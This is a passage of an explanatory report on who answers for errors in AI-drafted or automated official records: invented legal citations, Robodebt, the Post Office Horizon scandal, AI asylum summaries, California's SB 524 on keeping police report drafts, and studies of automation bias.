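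A made-up example shows how much this could skew the known faults. Suppose that out of 1,000 orders written with AI, 20 cite an invented case and another 100 contain a slanted account of the evidence. If the parties detect half of the invented cases but only 2 per cent of the slanted accounts, ten invented cases and two slanted accounts will become public. Invented citations would then make up 83 per cent of the known faults but only 17 per cent of all faults.

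Sometimes people detect AI text by luck. At a California court hearing in July 2026, a prosecutor found the line "Here's a polished professional version" in a treatment provider's report on a defendant's progress. The judge told the defence lawyer to tell the provider that such language was unacceptable, and the lawyer offered to submit a corrected report, according to the Davis Vanguard's *Yolo County Judge Flags AI-Generated Language in Court Document* (2026). If the provider deleted only that line, the rest of the report could still be AI-written, but there would no longer be any sign of it.

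Detection also depends on the defence's resources. The Nevada County public defender's office represents most of the county's criminal defendants but has less than half the district attorney's budget, according to a petition by Kjoller's lawyers quoted in the Daily Journal's *Prosecutor accused of AI hallucinations in habeas brief*. Kjoller also had help from Civil Rights Corps, a national non-profit. Its lawyers found the errors in the other cases only after the brief in his case gave them a reason to look, and by then one of the other briefs had been in the court file for 78 days. A defendant with an overworked lawyer and no outside help might never have learned about the errors.

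Counts of AI errors in court filings are difficult to interpret. The researcher Damien Charlotin has recorded more than 130 court filings in California that contain falsehoods from generative AI, according to the Los Angeles Times. The number could rise because lawyers are making more mistakes, because more of them use AI, or because their opponents have started to check. The error rate is unknown because nobody knows how many filings lawyers wrote with AI.

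People probably also answer for AI errors less often than the known cases suggest. An official usually has to explain a mistake only after someone else has found it, so most of the errors nobody answered for are missing from the known cases.

Better software may make invented citations less common. Many legal tools now link each citation to a database, although a 2024 Stanford study found that two leading products still made mistakes in 17 to 33 per cent of queries. Their makers told Wu that the products have improved considerably since then. But invented citations also alerted people to the use of AI in Nevada County, New Jersey and Quebec, and an order with correct citations and a mistaken account of a knife would attract no attention.

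### The cases compared

| | Nevada County prosecutors | Judge Wingate | Judge Neals | Quebec judge | Arizona sentencing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who drafted it?** | Two deputies; Maxwell says she used AI for editing | A law clerk using Perplexity | An intern using ChatGPT | The judge, using AI | The victim's sister wrote the words; AI supplied his face and voice |
| **Who signed or adopted it?** | The deputies, with the district attorney's name on every brief | The judge | The judge | The judge | The judge praised the video before passing sentence |
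| **How did the fault surface?** | One judge and several defence lawyers checked the citations | The state's lawyers challenged the order | The company's lawyers checked the quotations | A newspaper reported it | It happened in open court |
| **What record existed?** | The filed briefs, but no known copies from before the AI edits | The first order, which the judge removed from the public docket | The withdrawn decision | The published judgment | The video and a transcript of the judge's remarks |
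| **Who has answered?** | The office conceded misconduct; a referee is investigating | The judge, in a letter to a senator | The judge, in a letter to a senator | No individual publicly; the courts issued guidelines | The judge, whose sentence the appeal court threw out |
| **What did the affected person get?** | Corrected or withdrawn briefs; Kjoller won a new bail hearing on other grounds | A corrected order | Withdrawal of the decision | No known remedy | A right to resentencing, which prosecutors are appealing |

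## Automated case processing: official inquiries and evaluations

An error in a court order usually affects one case, but when a public body applies a faulty system to thousands of people, it may lead to a public inquiry with the power to make officials testify and hand over their emails. The inquiries into Australia's Robodebt scheme and the British Post Office's Horizon software produced far more evidence about who knew what than the cases about invented citations did.

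Robodebt compared two sets of records and did some division, while Horizon kept branch accounts. Neither was AI in today's sense, because neither learned from data or wrote text. They are still relevant because officials treated a computer's output as proof, and the people accused had to show that it was wrong. This didn't require an opaque system, since anyone could have checked Robodebt's arithmetic by hand.

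### How Robodebt invented debts

In Australia, a person's unemployment benefit depends on what they earn in each fortnight, but employers report earnings to the tax office for longer periods, often a whole year. Robodebt compared the two sets of figures and told people to explain any differences online. If someone didn't reply, or simply confirmed the employer's total, the system spread that total evenly over the period and treated the average as the person's real income.

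Mia, an invented claimant, earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight for the other half. In this simplified version of the real rules, the first $100 of earnings doesn't affect the benefit, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
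|---|---|---|
| What Mia earned | $2,000 | $0 |
| What the system assumed she earned | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | $500 |
| Benefit the system thought she was due | None claimed | $50 |

The system calculates that the government overpaid Mia by $450 in each of 13 fortnights, a total of $5,850. A 10 per cent penalty brings the demand to $6,435, although she owes nothing. If her employer had reported the exact dates she worked, the system would have averaged her pay over those fortnights only and found no debt.

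To clear her name, Mia would need payslips from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. The Royal Commission's overview, published in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), reports that only about 40 per cent of people made contact during the 2015 pilots. The department could therefore expect to average most people's incomes. By late January 2017 it had raised debts by averaging incomes against 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those in the online scheme.

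### How the legal doubts disappeared

The Department of Human Services devised and ran the scheme, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and the law behind it. In late 2014, lawyers at Social Services warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, which required officials to consider actual fortnightly income. In February 2015, ministers received a briefing that said the law would have to change. Scott Morrison, the social services minister and later prime minister, signed the briefing and agreed that the departments should work on the changes.

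By 3 March the warning was gone. The version for cabinet did not mention averaging, stated that no new legislation was needed, and claimed that the new approach would not change how officials assessed income.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) traces that claim to Mark Withnell, who worked under Malisa Golightly at Human Services. On 26 February Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, told Golightly that the way income was calculated could not change without legislation. The next day Withnell told two Social Services officials that the revised plan would not use averaging. He then deleted the references to averaging from the proposal and added the sentence about no change in how income was calculated. The commission found that he knew the scheme still depended on averaging. It thought the most likely explanation was that Golightly's demands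 had worn him down, but it did not accept this as an excuse.

The doubts came back in 2017, when the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, began examining the scheme. Social Services obtained new advice from one of its own lawyers that averaging was acceptable "as a last resort". The advice cited no legislation or case. The department sent it to the Ombudsman without the 2014 advice. When the Ombudsman asked for more, officials supplied the 2014 advice but falsely claimed that the scheme had since changed to deal with the problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman or tried to.

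The Ombudsman's April 2017 report found that Robodebt's rules matched the law, and ministers cited it against critics for years. The Royal Commission later held that the report had given the scheme a "veneer of legitimacy", according to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*.

Meanwhile, members of an appeals tribunal were cancelling individual debts because an average could not prove what somebody had earned. Human Services corrected those debts but kept averaging other people's income. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so other claimants couldn't easily learn of them. In August 2018 an outside law firm wrote in a draft advice that averaging was unlawful, but nobody had the firm finalise the advice, and nobody acted on it. The government stopped raising debts from averages alone only after its most senior legal adviser reached the same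 conclusion in September 2019.

The problem of many hands explains only part of this. Several people put the legal problem in writing, but officials concealed it, corrected it one case at a time, or left the advice in draft. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not. It also recommended publishing tribunal decisions that raise significant legal points.

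### Who answered for Robodebt

The Royal Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, referred six people to the anti-corruption commission in July 2023. The commission declined to investigate. It reopened the matter after its inspector found that its own commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, and then held 35 days of private hearings. In March 2026 it published findings of serious corrupt conduct against Withnell and Wilson. It cleared the other four, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, the former head of Human Services.

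Withnell and Wilson had both retired by then, and the commission referred neither for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence. It could compel witnesses to answer, but a criminal court can't use those answers against them. A prosecutor therefore couldn't have used Withnell's admission that he had written the misleading changes, which had helped identify him as their author.

The two inquiries disagreed about Morrison. Holmes thought that he should have asked why new legislation was no longer considered necessary, and that by not asking he allowed cabinet to be misled. The National Anti-Corruption Commission replied that this was one of 51 proposals from a single portfolio, and that ministers working that fast had to rely on summaries and on the assurances of department heads. It added that if Morrison had asked, officials would probably have reassured him.

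That account of a busy government is realistic but rather alarming. The minister relied on the department head's signature, the department head relied on officials, and some of those officials had relied on what Withnell told them. Ray Dolan's judge similarly relied on a chain of documents.

The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. It paid about A$112 million more in 2022 under a class-action settlement. The Federal Court approved another A$475 million in June 2026, but the last group of payments will not start until mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 people will share that sum, and The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) puts the government's total cost above A$2.4 billion. Ministers had expected the package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over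 five years.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The Post Office began installing Fujitsu's Horizon software in 1999. If the software showed more money than a branch had, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran the branch liable for the difference, and often prosecuted. *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (Payne, 2025) reports that about 1,000 people across the UK were wrongly convicted between 1999 and 2015. Some 236 went to prison, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*. The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what they went through.

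A change in the law made these prosecutions easier. According to Mayer Brown (2025), section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required a party using a computer record as evidence to show that the computer had been operating properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, decided that this rule served "no useful purpose", according to the Law Gazette. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* notes that the Post Office had argued for the change in 1999. Parliament's repeal of section 69 took effect in 2000, leaving courts with a common-law presumption that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary.

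Suppose Horizon recorded £50,000 at a branch that had only £40,000. Under the old rule, the prosecution needed evidence that Horizon was working, but under the presumption it could treat the missing £10,000 as a fact unless the subpostmaster produced evidence of a fault. The Post Office and Fujitsu held the information about bugs, and the Post Office did not disclose it. The subpostmaster needed the records to show that there was a bug, but she had little idea which records to ask for unless she already knew about the bug.

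The prosecution still formally had to prove theft or another offence beyond reasonable doubt, but once a court accepted that money was missing, defendants who could only say they didn't know where it went had a weak defence.

Section 69 might not have saved the subpostmasters. An organisation that insisted its data was always accurate could probably have found an employee willing to vouch for that data. But a defence lawyer could then have asked the employee about known faults, and a named person would have been answerable for any false assurance.

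In January 2025 the UK Ministry of Justice published *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, which invited views on reforming the legal presumption that computers work correctly. The government acknowledged that no new rule could stop a party from misleading a court, but said a change could help defendants question computer evidence. By September 2026 it had apparently not announced a decision, so the presumption seems to remain in force.

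The presumption suits AI even less. A language model can run exactly as its makers intended and still produce a false sentence, so evidence that it was "operating correctly" would not show that the sentence was true. Probable Futures, a research project that responded to the consultation, wants prosecutors to acknowledge the errors of such technology as important evidence for the defence. It also wants developers and prosecutors to be required to show that a system is reliable.

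### Who has answered for Horizon

Williams's inquiry heard 298 witnesses and examined about 2.3 million pages, according to NZ Herald's *Inquiry reveals Post Office scandal drove 13 people to suicide*. In his first volume, published in July 2025, he concluded that some senior and junior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original Horizon system could make errors. The Post Office still "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

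That volume covers the harm to victims and their compensation. Williams left his findings on who was at fault to a later volume, according to The Independent's *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame*. The later volume does not seem to have appeared yet, and an inquiry can't find anyone civilly or criminally liable. Paula Vennells, the Post Office's former chief executive, told the inquiry that she had made mistakes and been "too trusting". She lost her CBE, a national honour, in 2024.

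By May 2026 the police had interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest under caution. They hoped to send files to prosecutors by early 2028, but warned that it could take up to five years longer unless the number of investigators doubled, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*. The Home Office had given the investigation £3.2 million since 2023 and allocated another £2.8 million for 2026–27. The publicly owned Post Office had paid one law firm £86 million. Headlines collected in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News* at the start of December 2026 reported 15 suspects.

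More than 500 subpostmasters who sued the Post Office won a £58 million settlement, most of which went on legal fees. After public outrage and the inquiry's first volume, payments to 9,100 victims passed £1.2 billion, according to the Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*.

### The Dutch childcare-benefit affair

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and often demanded a whole year's childcare benefit back over small paperwork mistakes. This case is closer to modern AI because the authority used a self-learning model to select applications for checking. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. But people had made the harsh repayment rules, and the model mainly helped decide who would face them.

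In December 2020 a parliamentary committee criticised ministers, officials, parliament itself and the courts. Mark Rutte's government resigned the next month. This was an unusually strong form of collective accountability, but Rutte also led the next government, and the resignation did not identify who had handled each parent's file.

### Traceable, but years late

These inquiries are evidence that responsibility can still be traced when decisions are automated. Eleven years after Withnell changed the cabinet proposal, investigators could establish what he changed, whom he misled and roughly why, because officials had left extensive records. The Royal Commission alone obtained more than 958,000 documents.

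The delay did damage, however. An innocent person blamed for a false debt or missing money could have had a very different life if someone had checked the computer in the first month rather than the tenth year. Delay also made the evidence less reliable. The anti-corruption commission noted that many witnesses' memories seemed partly shaped by what they had since heard at the Royal Commission.

The inquiries cost little compared with the harm. Australia budgeted about A$30 million for its Royal Commission, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), just over 1 per cent of Robodebt's total cost. But no government will spend A$30 million on one claimant. Robodebt and Horizon attracted inquiries because the same error harmed thousands of people who could find each other. An AI tool that makes a different mistake in each file may never produce such a group, so Dolan would need a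 much cheaper way to trace the mistake in his file.

### AI summaries of asylum interviews

The UK Home Office has tested a language model that summarises asylum interviews. The transcripts can exceed 50 pages, and the official deciding the case normally has to read the whole transcript. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) found that officials with summaries spent an average of 23 minutes (32 per cent) less reviewing each transcript.

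Specialists checked every summary before an official saw it and removed 9 per cent for being inaccurate or leaving out information. In a survey of officials who received the remaining summaries, 23 per cent were not fully confident in them, but only 26 people responded, so this was about six officials.

The Home Office concluded that the tool did not affect the quality of decisions. A sample of decisions made with it passed quality checks about as often as decisions made without it. But the specialists had already removed the summaries they knew to be bad. Without that screening, about 90 of every 1,000 summaries given to officials would be faulty if the error rate stayed the same. Officials might catch many of these, but the trial did not test whether they would.

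None of the 11 officials interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence, because people can misjudge how a tool affects them, as some Manchester police officers apparently did with Draft One.

In principle, an official can find what a summary left out, because the full transcript is still available. But the designers chose not to include references to the transcript, to keep the pilot technically simple. An official who wants to find an omission must read the whole transcript, which takes much of the time the summary was supposed to save. References would help an official check what the summary includes, but they would not point to passages the summary left out.

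Asylum applicants may be unable to tell whether an AI summary contributed to a refusal. Suppose a woman says that police searched her sister's house after she fled. The summary leaves this out, and the official refuses her claim because nobody seems to be looking for her. She can see that the refusal doesn't mention the search, but she can't tell whether the official disbelieved her or never read that part of her account. SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system* reports that applicants are not told when officials use these tools in their cases, so she may not even know that there was a summary to ask for.

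It is unclear how widely officials now use the tool. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) gives January 2026 as the intended launch date, but an undated ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* says the Home Office had not yet introduced it. According to EIN, the legal opinion stresses that the tool creates new text instead of indexing the original. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) calls for an independent investigation and remedies for affected applicants.

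### AI transcription in social work

British social workers increasingly use AI to transcribe conversations with families and turn them into case notes. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, interviewed social workers about these tools for *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026). Some valued the time the tools saved, but others had seen serious errors, including a note that recorded suicidal thoughts nobody had mentioned. The social workers also differed widely in how long they spent checking the notes. Interviews can't establish how often such errors reach a finished record.

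Unlike an asylum official reading somebody else's interview, a social worker was usually part of the conversation and may notice that a sentence is wrong. Omissions are harder to notice, as with the AI summaries of care notes. If the council deletes the recording, the social worker can check the text only against her memory and any notes she took. A mother who insists months later that she never spoke of suicide would then be contradicting an official record, much as Dolan was when he denied having a knife.

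## Rules that keep a record of who wrote what

If a council kept the recording of a social worker's visit and the AI tool's first draft of the note, it could check in minutes whether a mother had spoken of suicide. Most public bodies can decide whether to keep such material. Since January 2026, however, a California law has required police to keep the first draft of any report that certain AI tools help to write.

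### Tracing one sentence

Suppose Ray Dolan's lawyer disputes the sentence "Dolan pulled a knife" in the signed police report. To trace it fully, she needs seven things:

| Item in the record | What it tells her about the sentence |
|---|---|
| Source passage, as sound and as transcript | Whether the guard accused Dolan, and whether the software transcribed the guard correctly |
| Model version | Which program wrote the draft, and whether it confused speakers in other reports too |
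| Instructions, including the officer's notes | Whether anybody told the software that Dolan had the knife |
| First draft | Whether the sentence was there before anyone started editing |
| Edits, with times | Whether somebody added or changed the sentence, and when |
| Editor | Whether the officer or a supervisor made each change |
| Signer | Who vouched for the sentence |

The items are most useful together. If the transcript is correct, the officer typed no notes, and the first draft has Dolan pulling the knife, then the model confused the two men and the officer missed the error. But if the first draft correctly has the friend pulling the knife, somebody later made a true sentence false. The signed report looks the same in both cases, but the second is much worse for whoever made the change.

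In most disputes the lawyer could manage with the recording, the officer's notes, the first draft and the signed report. Comparing the draft with the signed report shows the net effect of the edits, though not who made them. The model version is more useful to an auditor looking for other reports with the same fault.

A notice that AI helped to write the report is much less useful. The lawyer learns from it that there may be a draft to ask for, which she could not have guessed from the prose. But the same notice can appear on a report with one AI-written sentence and on a report with forty, so she cannot learn from it who wrote the sentence about the knife.

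### What California requires

Senator Jesse Arreguín wrote California's law, SB 524, and the state's public defenders sponsored it. Their director, Kate Chatfield, argued in Senator Jesse Arreguín's office's *Governor Signs Bill Requiring Law Enforcement to Disclose Use of AI* that everyone in the legal system deserves to know who wrote a police report. The law is now section 13663 of the California Penal Code, and its main requirements are:

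- **Disclosure.** The report must name every AI program used and state that it "was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence".
- **Signature.** The officer who prepared the report must verify that they reviewed it and that its facts are true and correct.
- **First draft.** The agency must keep the first version that the AI produced for as long as it keeps the report.
- **Audit trail.** For the same period, the agency must keep a log that identifies who used the AI and any recordings it worked from.

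The law does not require police to keep the model version, the officer's notes or later edits. An earlier version of the bill from the California Legislature (2025) would have made them keep every draft. Under the final version, Dolan's lawyer could discover that a true sentence had become false but might not find out whether the officer or a supervisor changed it.

The recording could also eventually be missing, unless some other rule requires departments to keep it. The Los Angeles Times' *San Diego looks at using AI to help officers write police reports* (2026) describes the law as requiring them to keep the footage, but the section requires only an audit trail that identifies it.

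The law covers tools that draft police narratives from body-worn or in-car cameras, and tools that turn an officer's dictated report into a narrative. It doesn't clearly cover a general chatbot when an officer types in notes and pastes the result into a report. The law applies only to state and local agencies, so it doesn't cover federal agents, such as the one in Chicago who used ChatGPT. It also doesn't cover the summary that Dolan's prosecutor read or the draft order that the judge signed.

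Under another provision, an AI draft does not count as the officer's statement. This is fair to officers, because they haven't yet adopted the text, and it should stop lawyers from presenting the software's mistakes as the officer's earlier account. A lawyer could presumably still use the draft to show that the officer left a false sentence in place.

The section sets no penalty for breaking these rules. It also gives courts no instructions on how to treat a report whose first draft is missing, so a judge would have to decide.

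### Utah's broader but thinner law

Utah acted first. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took effect in May 2025 and covers any police report or other law enforcement record that someone created wholly or partly with generative AI. It would therefore apply to an officer who used a general chatbot. But it requires much less evidence of what the software wrote:

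| | California | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| **Source passage** | The log must identify the recording | Not required |
| **Model version** | Only the program's name | Not required |
| **Instructions and officer's notes** | Not required | Not required |
| **First draft** | Required | Not required |
| **Later edits and editors** | Only the person who used the AI | Not required |
| **Signer** | Must verify that the facts are true and correct | Must certify having read and reviewed the record for accuracy |

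With only Utah's disclaimer and certification, Dolan's lawyer would learn that AI had contributed something and that the officer claimed to have checked it.

A second Utah bill, *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), would have required agencies to publish their AI policies and safeguard settings, such as minimum editing or planted errors, so the public could see whether an agency let officers turn these safeguards off. Breaking the bill's rules would not have been grounds for excluding evidence. According to FastDemocracy's 2026 record of the bill, the Senate passed it 28 to 0, but the House struck its enacting clause in March, so it did not become law.

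### How police and suppliers responded

Draft One did not save drafts when California passed its law. EFF predicted that Axon would have to change the product, or that police would have to save drafts some other way or stop using it. Axon has since added an optional feature that saves drafts. According to Axon's guide, the feature also logs when someone downloads or deletes a draft and when an administrator changes the retention settings. Getting rid of an inconvenient draft should therefore leave a record.

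The feature doesn't guarantee compliance, because a department has to turn it on and can then set drafts to be deleted automatically with the footage. Axon warns departments not to do this if they keep reports for longer than footage, and in California doing so would break the law. Officers can also discard a draft, add details and generate another. It is unclear from the guide whether the discarded version is kept, though it could be the one a defence lawyer most wants to see.

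Fresno police said they already had disclosures and audit trails and needed only to put the disclosure on every page, according to Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* repeats the law's requirements almost item by item. But written policies are weak evidence of what departments do, and nobody seems to have published an audit of how many keep first drafts.

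In its 2025 order *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the San Diego Police Department said it did not authorise any generative AI program to write reports. But in July 2026 it asked suppliers for information about such programs, with an estimated contract value of $500,000 to $3 million. Los Angeles has signed a $235 million deal with Axon that includes a drafting tool, the Los Angeles Times reports. So the law has not made large departments give up on the technology, and its rules may soon apply to far more reports.

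### Two orders in Maricopa County

In November 2026, ABC15 reported on two Arizona orders in which the difference between disclosing AI use and showing what the AI wrote mattered. Daniel Fenzel, a Maricopa County court commissioner, issued both orders. He decides whether police have probable cause, or reasonable grounds, to hold a suspect.

The first was the drink-driving case in which a state trooper had used Truleo. The trooper described a car travelling at over 100 mph, a smell of alcohol and all six signs of impairment in an eye test. According to ABC15, Fenzel wrote that he was "unable to meaningfully weigh" whether AI had written the allegations, because the trooper's original account was not included. He therefore could not find probable cause.

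Arizona's Department of Public Safety replied that the trooper "remains the author" and must check each draft against the body-camera footage, as Pereira and Watts report in *AI in arrest report prompts judge to release DUI suspect*. The rule is reasonable, but the notice on the report didn't show whether this trooper had followed it.

In the second case, police in Gilbert used Draft One to report that a woman had held a knife in front of a relative's face. Fenzel rejected the felony assault charge for a reason unrelated to AI. According to the narrative, the woman had made no specific threats and had not moved towards the alleged victim. He found probable cause for the lesser charges. But he gave the evidence only limited weight because he had little information about how much the AI had contributed, ABC15 reports. The same uncertainty had blocked the first case completely, so police can't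 tell from the two orders how much information is enough.

News reports on the orders mention no appeal. According to Hindustan Times' *US court releases DUI suspect after officer uses AI*, Fenzel said the drink-driving case could still go ahead, and the driver later missed a court date. Gilbert police said they knew of no other commissioner in the county who had made such findings. Two orders from one commissioner at this early stage don't settle how other courts will treat AI-written reports.

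### The incentive to keep drafts, or to stay silent

Storing drafts creates disclosure work, but Fenzel's orders give police a reason to do it. A trooper who had attached both the original account and the AI's version could have answered Fenzel's question.

The trooper could also have avoided the question by leaving out the notice. Fenzel would then have seen an ordinary-looking report and probably found probable cause. Where disclosure is voluntary, rulings like his can leave officers who admit to using AI worse off than those who don't. Mandatory disclosure reduces this problem because leaving out the notice breaks a rule, but somebody still has to catch the omission.

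Maricopa County's prosecutors have tried to solve the problem with better wording. Two days before the Gilbert arrest, they sent police a sample notice, while admitting that they did not know what judges wanted. In it, the officer states that AI served "solely as an administrative writing aid" and that the officer provided all the factual information. That might be accurate for software that corrects grammar, but it would be misleading for Draft One, which writes the whole first draft. Even an accurate notice would give Fenzel only another assertion by the officer, with no draft to compare.

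Elsewhere, prosecutors in King County, Washington, refused to accept AI-written narratives in September 2024, and Connecticut's prosecutors imposed a moratorium in 2026, according to Police1. A ban is simple, but it works only if officers obey it. An officer who secretly uses a chatbot at home will leave less evidence than one who uses an approved tool with a log.

### The proposed federal evidence rule

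In the United States, proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would also restrict machine-generated evidence when a party offers it without an expert witness and the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. The evidence would have to help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, and come from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. According to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (2026), the rule is meant to stop parties from avoiding the test for experts by submitting software output directly.

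Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) describes law professor Jeffrey Bellin's example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. Bellin argues that no current rule squarely prevents this testimony.

But the draft drew strong objections. A trial lawyers' association feared it would cover routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage, and others thought the cost of technical experts would favour richer parties. The Justice Department predicted "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation" in a letter, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

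In May 2026 the advisory committee postponed action while it studied a survey of nearly 1,000 judges and planned a symposium (Overley, *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*, 2026). In June the committee above it sent the rule back for more study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that even a revised version is more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

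The rule would have done little for Dolan anyway. Federal evidence rules don't bind state courts and mostly don't apply to bail or sentencing hearings, and he pleaded guilty without a trial. The rule would also test whether a machine's conclusion was reliable, not who wrote a sentence in a report that an officer signed.

### Britain's public register of tools

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard covers tools, not individual documents. A public body using the standard publishes what a tool does, what data it uses, how it affects decisions and who is responsible for it. In 2024 the government made the standard compulsory for central departments through policy, not statute, with exemptions for sensitive information. Police forces can publish records voluntarily.

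People can use such a register to work out which questions to ask. An asylum applicant might learn from it that the Home Office uses AI to summarise interviews, but not whether an official used a summary in her case or what the summary left out.

### Costs, privacy and unread logs

California's police chiefs and its largest police officers' association objected to the administrative burden of SB 524, though the association's president thought later amendments had improved it. Storing the drafts should not be expensive. A standard Draft One narrative is 300 to 500 words, so the 3,000 reports that Palm Beach County's sheriff's office found would add about 1.2 million words, or less than 10 megabytes of plain text.

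Reading the drafts takes more work, because prosecutors have to look for differences that might help the defence. Software can highlight those differences, but somebody has to judge whether they matter. Still, the comparison can reveal important discrepancies before anyone is charged, such as a draft and a signed report that differ on who held a knife. Agencies will have more work too if they must produce prompts and logs years later for civil lawsuits and public-records requests, as Police1 warns they may.

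Keeping drafts can also preserve false and private information. *SB 524* (2025), an analysis for the California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cites a healthcare worker's testimony that an AI tool described an HIV-positive patient as an "intravenous drug user" because the patient had mentioned pine needles in the yard. If a police tool made this mistake and the officer removed it from the report, California's law would still require the department to keep the draft. The draft would be valuable evidence of how the software fails, but the patient would have good reason to want few people to see it.

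An agency could reduce the risk by storing drafts separately, limiting access to them and clearly marking them as unverified. California also bars suppliers from selling or sharing the information that police give them to process, except for the agency's purposes or under a court order. But the law lets suppliers access this information for troubleshooting, reducing bias, improving accuracy and "system refinement", a term that could cover many uses.

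The logs may also go unread. A busy lawyer who never plays the recording is unlikely to compare two versions of a report. Agencies could partly make up for this by checking a random sample themselves. Axon's software lets an administrator download the original drafts by officer, so a department could pick 50 reports a month, compare each draft with its recording and signed version, and see which officers regularly sign drafts that contain errors. California's law doesn't require such checks.

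### A complete trail with nobody answering

Heilbrunn (2026) makes a more fundamental objection in *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility*. He distinguishes accountability from auditability, which is the ability to reconstruct a process and check that people followed procedure. In his example of AI-assisted recruitment, the data scientist, software supplier, recruiter and manager can each explain their own part in rejecting an applicant, but none of them can answer for the whole decision.

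Heilbrunn goes further, arguing that as organisations get better at auditing decisions, it becomes harder to find anyone who can take responsibility for them. He supports this with philosophical argument and imagined workplaces, not measurements. The Robodebt inquiries give reason to doubt it, because investigators relied on officials' own records to identify who had altered the cabinet proposal.

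His narrower point is sound, though. Many of the Robodebt records existed for years before anyone had to answer for them. A log can even help people avoid answering if each can point to a completed step. In Dolan's county, the officer could show a signature, the supervisor an approval, the police chief a written policy and the supplier a warning in the manual that users must check every draft. All these entries could be accurate while Dolan stayed in jail. The EU's logging duties for high-risk AI carry the same risk if officials treat a complete log as sufficient.

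The signature requirement in California's law comes closest to making someone answer for a report, because the officer personally vouches for the facts. But an overloaded officer may sign without having had time to check the draft. The audit trail identifies the person who used the AI but need not identify the person who set the workload. The law doesn't require anyone to ask either of them why the report says Dolan held the knife.

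## Human review, explanation and redress

A complete log of Ray Dolan's police report would show which officer signed it. That helps Dolan only if having to sign makes the officer check the draft, or if someone later has to explain the false sentence and undo its effects.

### Checking a machine that is usually right

Automation bias can make people accept a machine's mistakes and also miss what the machine misses. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, measured both effects with 80 students on a simple flight simulator. The students had to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a map and some gauges, and press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the plane passed certain points. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events. These students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right.

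The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid responded to 59 per cent of those six on average, while students without it responded to 97 per cent of them. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

The aided students still did better overall, giving about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for students without the aid. An agency could therefore truthfully say that a tool like this improves accuracy. But a human reviewer's job is to catch the machine's mistakes, and the aid made people worse at noticing the events it missed.

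The students didn't trust the aid blindly. They guessed that it announced 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent. Those who felt it let them off-load responsibility made more errors.

Skitka then tested some remedies on another 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Having a second person made no significant difference. Neither did adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions, or telling students during training that they must check them. Training that explained automation bias helped somewhat. Students who received it wrongly obeyed the aid 2.6 times out of six on average, compared with 3.8 after normal training, but it did not reduce the number of events they missed when the aid was silent.

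These results are discouraging for police reports. A statement that the officer has reviewed the draft resembles the "Verify" label, and a supervisor's approval resembles the second person. Training might help officers reject a false sentence about a knife, but it might not help them notice that the draft leaves out the friend who held it.

Experience doesn't remove the problem. In simulated flights described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. The experimenters had reminded them of five other signs of fire, and the pilots said afterwards that the warning alone was not enough to justify a shutdown. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots also tended to "remember" signs that had not been there.

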